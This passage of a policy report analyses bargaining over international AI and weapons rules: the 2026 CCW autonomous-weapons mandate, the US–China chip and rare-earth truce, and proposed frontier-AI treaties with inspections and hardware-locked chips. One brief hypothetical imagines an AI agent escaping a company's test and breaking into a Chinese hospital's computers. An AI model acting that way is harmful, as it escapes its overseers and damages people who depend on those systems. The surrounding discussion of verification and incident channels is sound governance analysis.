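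Thöni told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", but reports of his remarks do not name them. Yeni Şafak, citing a Swiss broadcaster, reports that the replacement was "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate", as does the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one.

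The mandate also keeps the consensus rule. China, India and Russia had all called for decisions by consensus in September, although the convention's normal practice already protected them. The rule matters more than the choice of verb, because the United States or Russia can refuse a binding protocol in 2028 just as easily as in 2026. They agreed to two years of drafting in exchange for softer wording, and they can ask for something else before they allow the next step.

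The opponents also made concessions. In September Russia's delegate had said that the group should remain "a forum for discussions" and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia nevertheless accepted a mandate to draft an instrument. The United States accepted a much shorter timetable than it had proposed. The new mandate goes further than the experts' 2023 instructions because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just its elements. The seven states still gave up more, because their proposal would have committed everyone to negotiating binding rules.

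### Where Israel, China and the Europeans stood

Reports agree that Israel opposed a binding treaty. Its delegate stressed in September that the experts' report did not prejudge the legal nature of anything in it, but said Israel was ready to continue the discussions.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the October resolution and had asked in September only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". RBC-Ukraine reports that The Guardian included it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were prepared to. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia objects, China's veto is "absorbed" in Tsebelis's sense, and China can appear to favour a treaty without revealing which terms it would accept.

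Reports conflict on whether France and Germany supported binding rules. The Guardian report lists both as opponents of new binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The American broadcaster NPR, as cited by IBTimes UK, counts both among at least 50 countries asking for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. The September transcript suggests that France's position was between these two. Its delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany's delegate called for "a meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding, and Britain's asked for a way forward with broad support. Other European countries went further. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, for example, co-sponsored the proposal for a treaty.

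### Whether anyone offered a payment

No offer of money, technology or help in another dispute in return for American or Russian consent appears in the press accounts of the conference or the transcripts of the September meetings. Someone may still have made one, since much of the bargaining was private. Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their meeting the same week, but the United States still declined to support a binding treaty.

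A payment would have been hard to design. China and India had objected to the expense of replacing CFCs, which other governments could cover. The United States and Russia object to the restriction itself, and a hundred mostly smaller countries probably could not offer them anything worth more than a weapon they think might decide a war.

Each safeguard deleted to win consensus makes the eventual rule less useful to the countries that want a treaty. A narrow exemption might do less damage. Turkey, for example, put on record its understanding that the experts' text allows autonomous functions for self-protection and navigation within limits that a human has authorised. An exemption for defending a ship against incoming missiles would leave a ban on hunting people intact, whereas dropping the predictability requirement weakens the rule for every weapon.

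### Keeping the military powers in the room

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nakamitsu acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was still open. In September, Singapore's delegate had made the more substantial argument that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the countries best able to develop and use these weapons.

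The critics mainly object to the delay. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had merely agreed to talk about the weapons "for the 14th year". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. According to Tegmark's colleague Anna Hehir, rules will be much harder to write once armies have used the weapons for years.

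That moment may be close or already past. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". Experts cited by the news agency DPA see no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ICRC and these experts may mean different things by "autonomous", because many drones now in use have only some autonomous functions.

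The case for waiting depends heavily on how fast the weapons spread. Suppose a binding protocol with the military powers would be worth 10 to the states that want one, and a treaty without those powers would be worth 4. If these states leave the convention now, they get 4. If they wait two years, they have some chance of getting 10 and can otherwise still leave and get 4. If either treaty loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a protocol is above about 16 percent. If the weapons spread so fast that the loss is 25 percent a year, the chance has to be above 52 percent.

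Nothing in the new mandate raises the chance that the United States or Russia will accept binding rules in 2028. Both can keep developing the weapons in the meantime, so they lose little from delay, which strengthens a veto holder in Winter's committee models. The experts' work may settle technical disagreements, but a chance above 52 percent is hard to justify, and even 16 percent may be optimistic for Russia. The case for waiting therefore depends on the weapons spreading slowly and on the supporters really leaving in 2028.

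### Writing the treaty somewhere else

Governments have moved weapons negotiations outside this convention before. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited countries that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one elsewhere, and they adopted it in September 1997. In February 2007 Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and the participants adopted a treaty in May 2008.

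The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. Brazil, one of the seven countries now seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons, has never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

It is no longer fair to call cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines "practically outlawed worldwide", as A News did after the 2021 conference. Russia has used both extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

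Those withdrawals support Singapore's argument, since the countries nearest to Russia decided it was too dangerous to stay in a ban that Russia had not joined. But around 160 countries remain in the mine treaty, and many of them have destroyed their stockpiles. A ban can restrain its members for decades without the main military powers, though the members most likely to leave are those that expect to fight a country outside it.

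The cluster munitions treaty also gave its members more bargaining power inside the CCW. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only some cluster munitions, mostly old ones. About 50 countries objected, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, because the protocol would have made weapons that treaty banned look acceptable. The treaty's members already had a stronger rule, so they could let the talks fail. In September 2026 Switzerland and Brazil had no such treaty on autonomous weapons.

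The General Assembly could be another forum, as Stop Killer Robots suggested before the conference. It can act without consensus, and 163 states have already voted for negotiations. Some observers and former military officials also want governments to prepare for a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom.

So far the threat to move the talks out of the CCW has been weak. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, and India and South Korea warned against splitting the talks. Panama suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days if its mandate stayed the same, but that would put little pressure on a government that wants less to happen. Panama also mentioned Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though by custom that conference would still decide by consensus.

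A good fallback reduces what must be offered for consent, as the nine towns' water filters did, but only if those making the offer would really use it. Diplomats argued in 2021 that a ban signed only by dozens of countries that make no autonomous weapons would be of little use. That argument is less convincing if, as Hehir says, the weapons are easy to buy or even to build. Many countries without them could have them in a few years, and a treaty could bind those countries before they do. It would not bind the armed groups and criminals she also worries about, though its members could agree not to supply them.

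An outside treaty could also trouble the military powers. If the Washington Post's account is right, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours editing a non-binding report, so their governments evidently care how other countries define and describe these weapons. They would lose that influence in a forum where they had no veto. States that want binding rules could start drafting an outside treaty before 2028, while the expert group is still at work, which would give the United States and Russia a reason to offer concessions in Geneva.

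## Chips and rare earths: the US–China truce of 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The United States controls the best AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. Since October 2025 each government has suspended some of its export controls on condition that the other does the same.

The US–China truce is a trade agreement and does not limit either country's AI work. But each government can in practice block any limit on frontier AI, and the truce is the best recent evidence of how the two bargain when each can hurt the other.

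### Two chokepoints

The Californian company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier AI. A Taiwanese company makes them, but American export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The US government first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

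China's advantage is in refining. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they are so similar chemically that a refinery may have to repeat the separation step hundreds of times to isolate one. China does about 90 percent of this refining. Manufacturers need small amounts of rare earths for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives.

*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three.

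China can do damage faster with its rare-earth controls than the United States can with its chip controls. A car factory stops when it runs out of rare-earth magnets, and some carmakers paused production within two months of China's first rare-earth controls. An AI company that can't buy new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind gradually. Each country can escape the other's controls in time, the United States by developing other refineries and China by making better chips.

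### From the first controls to the truce

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) traces China's mineral controls back to December 2024. Set beside the main American measures, they look like this:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widened its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
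| April 2025 | Raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent and required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Raised tariffs on American goods to 125 percent and required licences for seven rare earths |
| June and July 2025 | Lifted limits on chip-design software and let Nvidia resume H20 sales | Agreed to approve more rare-earth exports |
| September 2025 | Extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | |
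| October 2025 | Threatened an extra 100 percent tariff | Restricted more rare earths, and foreign goods containing them |

China's October controls were much broader than its April controls. They required a licence even for some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Euro2day, relaying the Financial Times, gives its main terms:

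| What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|
| Suspended the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year |
| Suspended port fees on Chinese shipping for a year | Agreed to suspend its measures against American-linked ships in response |
| Cut a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl from 20 to 10 percent | Promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |

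The following month China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April for seven rare earths, and the United States kept its restrictions on the most advanced chips. Trump said after the meeting that Nvidia would talk to China about chip exports, but that the leaders had not discussed the most powerful chips.

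### The decisions on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet earlier American limits. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped sales anyway. When the administration agreed in July to let sales resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to rare earths, telling reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

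In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 chip sales to China. By then Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the chip, and they later discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025, less than six weeks after the truce, Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. It is still the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of "a paucity of orders" for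 the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips.

Another explanation is that Chinese companies had a better option. Export controls applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a data centre in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Both explanations imply that permission to buy the H200 was worth less to China than the chip's processing power suggests.

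### Three summits and a rule

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced permanent bodies to discuss trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. In September the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

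Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published a rule to end the rental of advanced chips. It took effect on the day the two presidents met. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

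The new rule also covers indirect customers, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by paying an intermediary to train a model on its behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The company also can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the department counts their combined capacity. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad may also need authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company.

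Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department considers these five countries likely routes for smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Investigators suspected it of diverting some of them to China, but the company denies this.

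On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the rule. It said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders. But the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

A week later China extended the suspension of its mineral ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027. The suspension also covers superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to the American military remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

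The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. The Chinese ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to respond. By 4 December the foreign ministry was warning against a "technological iron curtain", but there was no sign that China had brought back the mineral ban.

### What each side delivered

After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and that this amounted to removing all the controls it had imposed on them since 2023. A general licence lets a company ship repeatedly without applying each time.

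China has delivered less than that. In September 2026, almost a year into the truce, the White House said that the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", CBS News reported. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, told VOA that China had suspended only the restrictions specific to the United States and that its general licensing requirements remained.

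Licensing lets a government adjust its pressure without breaking a written promise. Officials can take six weeks or six months over an application, and a company waiting for magnets can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate. Verifying the truce would require comparing shipments with an agreed quantity, but the phrase "appropriate levels" does not specify one.

The United States allowed the chip sales it had announced, but few sales followed, mainly because of decisions in China. Other promises are also unfinished. American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that China had not bought all the farm goods it had promised. China wanted lower tariffs on its consumer goods before committing to more. The plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods still had no start date after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

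### Reward or exchange?

Critics can describe these events as a successful threat, in which China restricted rare earths and the United States loosened its chip controls. Another reading is that each government answered the other's restriction with one of its own, and then both suspended them. Comparing each concession with the position before the threats began helps to judge between the two readings.

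The October truce fits the second account well. When the leaders met, the American subsidiary rule was a month old and China's new rare-earth controls were three weeks old. Suspending both returned the two countries roughly to where they had been in late September. China's commerce ministry announced the two suspensions in the same document and for the same period.

The July decision fits the first account better. The United States was removing a restriction on the H20 that it had imposed only in April, so Nvidia regained the market it had lost. But China kept its April licensing requirements and promised only to approve more exports. Lutnick's remark is an official admission that rare earths influenced the decision, although his government had other reasons, including its later share of the revenue.

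The H200 decision is the strongest evidence for a reward, because it allowed China a better chip than it could legally have bought before the dispute. It is also the decision least clearly linked to rare earths. Trump did not present it as part of the truce, and the case for a connection relies mainly on timing. Nvidia had long argued for more sales to China, and the government would receive a quarter of the revenue. A desire to secure the supply of minerals may have contributed, but the decision would make sense without it.

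Commentators have drawn some of the other links. VOA reported that the mineral ban of December 2024 was "widely seen" as retaliation for American chip restrictions. The Chinese researcher Zhou Mi described the extension of November 2026 as "goodwill and flexibility", but the announcement, as Xinhua reported it, gives dates and no reason.

The new American rule is evidence against explaining the truce simply as an exchange of rewards. China had kept its October controls and its mineral ban suspended for a year, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions anyway. China did not retaliate immediately, although it had done so in October 2025.

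China's leverage may still have prevented stricter rules. American media reported before the Shenzhen summit that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips, and he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." If he held back because he feared losing rare earths, China gained from its threat even though the US didn't loosen any chip controls. Such gains are hard to measure because outsiders rarely learn which rules a government has decided not to adopt.

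On balance, the October truce was an exchange in which each side suspended measures against the other, but China's ability to cut off minerals probably made the United States more cautious afterwards. The United States allowed H20 chip sales to China partly in exchange for rare earths. The public record does not support a firm conclusion about the H200 decision.

### A new restriction as something to trade

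Mutual suspension is an attractive inducement because neither side has to hand over money or accept more of a dangerous activity. It also has a weakness seen in the case of the nine towns.

Suppose the downstream towns close their bridge to the upstream town's lorries in September, and the upstream town cuts off their electricity in October. In November both sides back down. Neither has lost much, and each has learned that it can impose a new restriction and then lift it in exchange for the removal of the other's. Both will therefore look for new restrictions to impose before the next talks.

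A government can easily invent a restriction if it expects to suspend it before it causes harm. The tributary town's factory posed a similar problem. But a measure can serve a real purpose and still be useful in a bargain, and it isn't clear that either country created its controls to bargain them away. Both governments had been restricting technology for security reasons for years, and the American subsidiary rule closed a gap that blacklisted companies could use.

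Fixing the baseline early would reduce the temptation. The two governments could agree that every control in force on a certain date may stay and that neither will add more while the truce lasts. They would then have to decide what counts as an addition. The Commerce Department says the new rule stops companies from evading existing limits and is "a logical extension" of them. China's ministry calls it a breach. Both positions are arguable, because the rule has an old aim but requires licences for thousands of transactions that did not need them before.

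The rule could become something to trade, because Washington can soften it in January before its full effects are felt. It is provisional, and the department will accept comments until 19 January 2027, nine days after the truce expires. Companies that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence. The timing might be a coincidence, since the department first had to resolve a dispute with the Treasury. According to Katten, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

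### Living from deadline to deadline

The first truce after Busan lasted a year, and its extension lasts two months. Short terms protect each side, like payment in instalments, because neither has to trust the other for long. If China stopped approving exports, the United States could let its own suspensions lapse within weeks.

The drawback of a short truce is that it needs more renewals, and each one can fail. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, a truce renewed once a year has a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, while one renewed every two months has a 74 percent chance. Renewals for shorter periods might be more likely to succeed, because less is at stake, but each would need a better than 99 percent chance for the two-month truce to be as likely to last the year as the annual one.

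Both sides can also use a deadline to ask for more. At the Shenzhen meeting Trump asked Xi to "do some more for our farmers". China's two suspensions expire 17 days apart, on 10 and 27 January, so if talks fail on the first date, China can still threaten to reimpose the second restriction. Glaser, however, considers the two expiry dates roughly aligned.

Short renewals matter even more to companies than to diplomats. A company deciding whether to build a refinery has to plan for the next ten years. If China guarantees supply for only two months at a time, the company has a good reason to build, unless it expects China to cut prices and drive it out of business. Chinese AI companies face the same choice over chips. According to Gulf News, Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, and the November rule has reportedly slowed some Chinese developers.

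These investments give each country a better outside option, as the water filters did for the nine towns. China will offer less for Nvidia's chips as its own improve, and the United States will offer less for Chinese minerals as other suppliers grow. The exchange of suspensions may therefore become less valuable and less stable, even if neither government breaks a promise.

The truce also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump can promise restraint only by his own departments, not by the next Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and want stricter chip controls. A bill introduced in April would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls "a pretty big red line" for the Chinese government.

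This helps explain Beijing's mild reaction in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option", because Chinese officials thought that other members of his administration were behind the new restrictions. Retaliation might have strengthened those members at Trump's expense. It would also have used up a threat that China may need more when Congress returns in January.

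### What the truce has bought on AI safety

The clearest result on AI is a plan for a channel that either government could use to warn the other about a serious incident. The leaders agreed to it in September 2026. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

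EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The channel would help only if someone in Washington had a duty to report it quickly and someone in Beijing knew whether to believe the report.

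The US and China linked their AI talks to trade. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they planned a second session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought talks on AI safety had become less likely because the Nvidia scandal had left Chinese officials unsure whom to deal with in Washington.

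Holding the AI and trade talks together makes it easier for the two governments to meet, since the senior negotiators are already present. It also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. If one side walked out over tariffs, the incident channel might stop working just when relations were at their worst. A separate channel between technical staff would avoid some of that risk, though it might get less attention from the leaders.

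The other result is the understanding on human control of military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would check compliance. In September the two militaries promised a related memorandum on preventing accidents, but they were still working on it in November because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

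The two countries do not appear to have traded chips, minerals or lower tariffs for either result. A warning channel benefits both and requires little of them, so they had reason to agree to it without further incentives. It would be an important achievement if it stopped an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not require anyone to develop AI more slowly.

Trump has explained why he won't do that. In September he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and said he intended to keep that lead. He also said he would rather not "integrate" with China's AI work, because a country in the lead does not open up to its rival. In Shenzhen he told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

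In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader this confident could refuse an equal agreement, and Trump's remark adds another obstacle. If he thinks China wants a slowdown because it is behind, he will tend to treat its warnings about AI as a negotiating tactic. Evidence of danger from American companies or from incidents in the United States would then persuade him more easily.

The truce also doesn't show how much China could offer in a deal to limit AI. Rare earths are probably the most valuable thing it could withhold, but there is no public sign that it has offered to supply them in return for restraint on AI. It has used them to resist tariffs and chip restrictions. This makes sense for a government trying to catch up, but each concession it wins on chips leaves it with less to offer for a limit on AI itself.

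## What proposed AI agreements offer states that could refuse

The US–China truce leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can. Researchers have proposed agreements that would limit frontier AI, and most of them offer something to states that might otherwise refuse. Four proposals differ in how much they offer and how hard they press:

| Proposal | Who could block it | What members receive | Condition | What refusers face |
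|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional benefit sharing | States that could develop dangerous AI outside the rules | AI systems, chips or money | Adopting safety standards | Loss of those benefits |
| Certification with trade limits | States with large markets or AI industries | Trade with other certified states | Enforcing standards on AI developers | Import bans, and possibly no chips |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and allies that supply chips | A share in the benefits of AI | Regulating frontier AI and keeping dangerous models from outsiders | No access to advanced chips |
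| Draft superintelligence agreement | The United States and China | Chips for monitored uses | Halting large training runs and accepting inspectors | Sanctions, then possibly force |

### Access in return for safety rules

Benefit sharing means giving other states part of the gains from AI, or access to AI systems, chips or know-how. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that countries with leading AI companies could share these benefits with states that adopt international safety standards. Some governments might otherwise refuse to adopt the standards for fear that they would hold back their own AI industries.

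Suppose a country with a few small AI companies wants cheap access to American models for its schools and hospitals. The United States could offer that access on the condition that the country's government makes its developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and lets inspectors check the results. If the government refuses, the country goes without the discount but faces no other penalty.

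The value of such an offer depends on what the country could get without it. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, so a subsidy would have helped considerably. But prices were falling, and people in most countries could download free models that were nearly as capable. A government has little reason to accept inspectors in return for a discount on a model when its citizens can use a similar one for free. Chips are a stronger inducement because they can't be downloaded, although a country without reliable electricity could make little use of them.

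Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose governments enforce its standards on AI developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A country would therefore join mainly to keep its customers and suppliers, which may also be why some small importers of CFCs joined the ozone treaty.

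The import ban gives the members much less leverage over a very large economy. If the United States declined to be certified, the other countries would have to stop buying American software, and many of them would probably drop the ban instead.

The size of the models an agreement covers also affects how many countries have something to lose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals by the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model before the rules apply. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, and other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous projects, but it also restricts countries with modest AI industries, which may then ask for compensation.

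Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would reserve the largest training runs for one international laboratory. Membership could itself be an incentive to agree, since a country that gave up its own frontier projects would gain a part in a shared one.

O'Keefe's (2024) *Chips for Peace* proposal is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he promised to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while reducing its dangers. Under the proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with states that joined them. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

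That offer is powerful for a country with no chip industry but weak for China, which makes its own chips and would start outside the alliance. China would keep its de facto veto, and the allies would still have to decide whether to limit their own AI while Chinese companies carried on.

### Seats for the United States and China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses that problem by giving the United States and China each a formal veto. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and either country could overrule its decisions.

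The United States and China would each also have a veto over other countries' projects. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could withhold it. A French company training a new translation model might therefore need a Chinese official's signature.

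In return for accepting this, other countries could generally buy chips from fellow members, while sellers would normally have to turn down non-members. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips without provoking a hostile response as an incentive to join. This incentive is unusual because most countries already have that freedom, and the draft would take it away from everyone and give it back to those who signed. A country that joined would gain no chips compared with today, but it would be much better off than if it stayed out once the two powers had signed.

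The offer doesn't include the machines that make chips. Even a sale of these machines between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might later withdraw. Chips usually last only a few years, so a member without a chip industry would depend on continued supplies.

A state that refused to join could still rent chips located in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, although Scher and colleagues say members could also end this access. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to develop superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions on its assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres.

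The United States and China could use their vetoes to protect themselves from the treaty's inspectors. A surprise inspection needs the Council's approval, so each could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers to make up for blocked inspections. Members could also act against a dangerous project without asking the Council first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably veto any criticism.

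Other states may ask for seats of their own, and Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation. The Netherlands, for example, would have a strong case because a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most detailed patterns on chips. Offering it a seat would cost no money, but it would create another permanent veto. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting a change, a Council of two would pass it 81 percent of the time and a Council of five only 59 percent.

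Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China's claim to the island makes its membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. This would leave Taiwan without a vote, even though few states are better able to block the agreement in practice.

### How hard it should be to leave

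A state that can leave easily will probably ask for less when it joins. It can also threaten to leave later, so a small incentive at the start may lead to further ones.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with severe consequences for leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and use that year to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. After that, it would face the same threat of force as any other country outside the agreement. A small country might comply, but nobody could easily make the United States or China hand over its data centres. They mention one possible solution, which is to let each power permanently shut down the other's chips.

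Finke prefers a shorter commitment, with a five-year term and only four months' notice for withdrawal. During those five years a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

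If the parties cannot even agree on an extension, Finke's agreement would presumably expire, which favours the state most eager to resume development. That state could ask for payment in return for agreeing to another two years. If the limit instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to lift it, the most cautious state would have the advantage and could ask for payment to let the others resume. Finke suggests that the parties could avoid a deadlock by naming in advance a smaller group whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase.

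The conditions for lifting a limit can also create new veto holders. Scher and colleagues would require, among other things, a jointly monitored global AI project. Finke points out that if the conditions also required a particular country to take part, that country would have considerable influence over whether the limit continued. It could stay out of the project because it feared AI, or because it wanted a larger share of the benefits.

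Another possible condition is a period without serious AI incidents. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A cyberattack that would otherwise have no political value could then delay AI development worldwide.

### Chips that need several governments' signatures

Aarne and Petrie consider building a veto into AI chips. Each chip would have a tamper-resistant processor to enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A small group of major states or blocs, which they call approvers, would have to sign every update to the rules. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current one would lock, so nobody could keep using an old version.

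If one approver refused to sign the next update, AI chips around the world could stop working when the current one expired. With three-month updates, an approver could threaten this four times a year. Aarne and Petrie warn that it could use the threat to extract excessive concessions. The threat would be most dangerous from an approver that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only everyone else's.

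Their main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the existing update, but it is hard to decide how many signatures an extension should require. If one is enough, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. Chips could report which rules they are running, but an owner might move some to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit.

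With voting, no single state could veto a change, but a large majority could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or make a leading country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major powers to insist on enough votes to block a change. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

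A better safeguard would be a basic set of rules that took effect when an update expired. Hospitals and banks could keep using AI while the governments argued, but nobody could use the chips for frontier research. An approver that refused to sign would have far less leverage. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions of the chips.

They also give an argument for keeping the veto. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, its development should perhaps require the consent of all the major powers. A state worried about safety, or about its share of the benefits, could use its veto to make the others take its concerns seriously.

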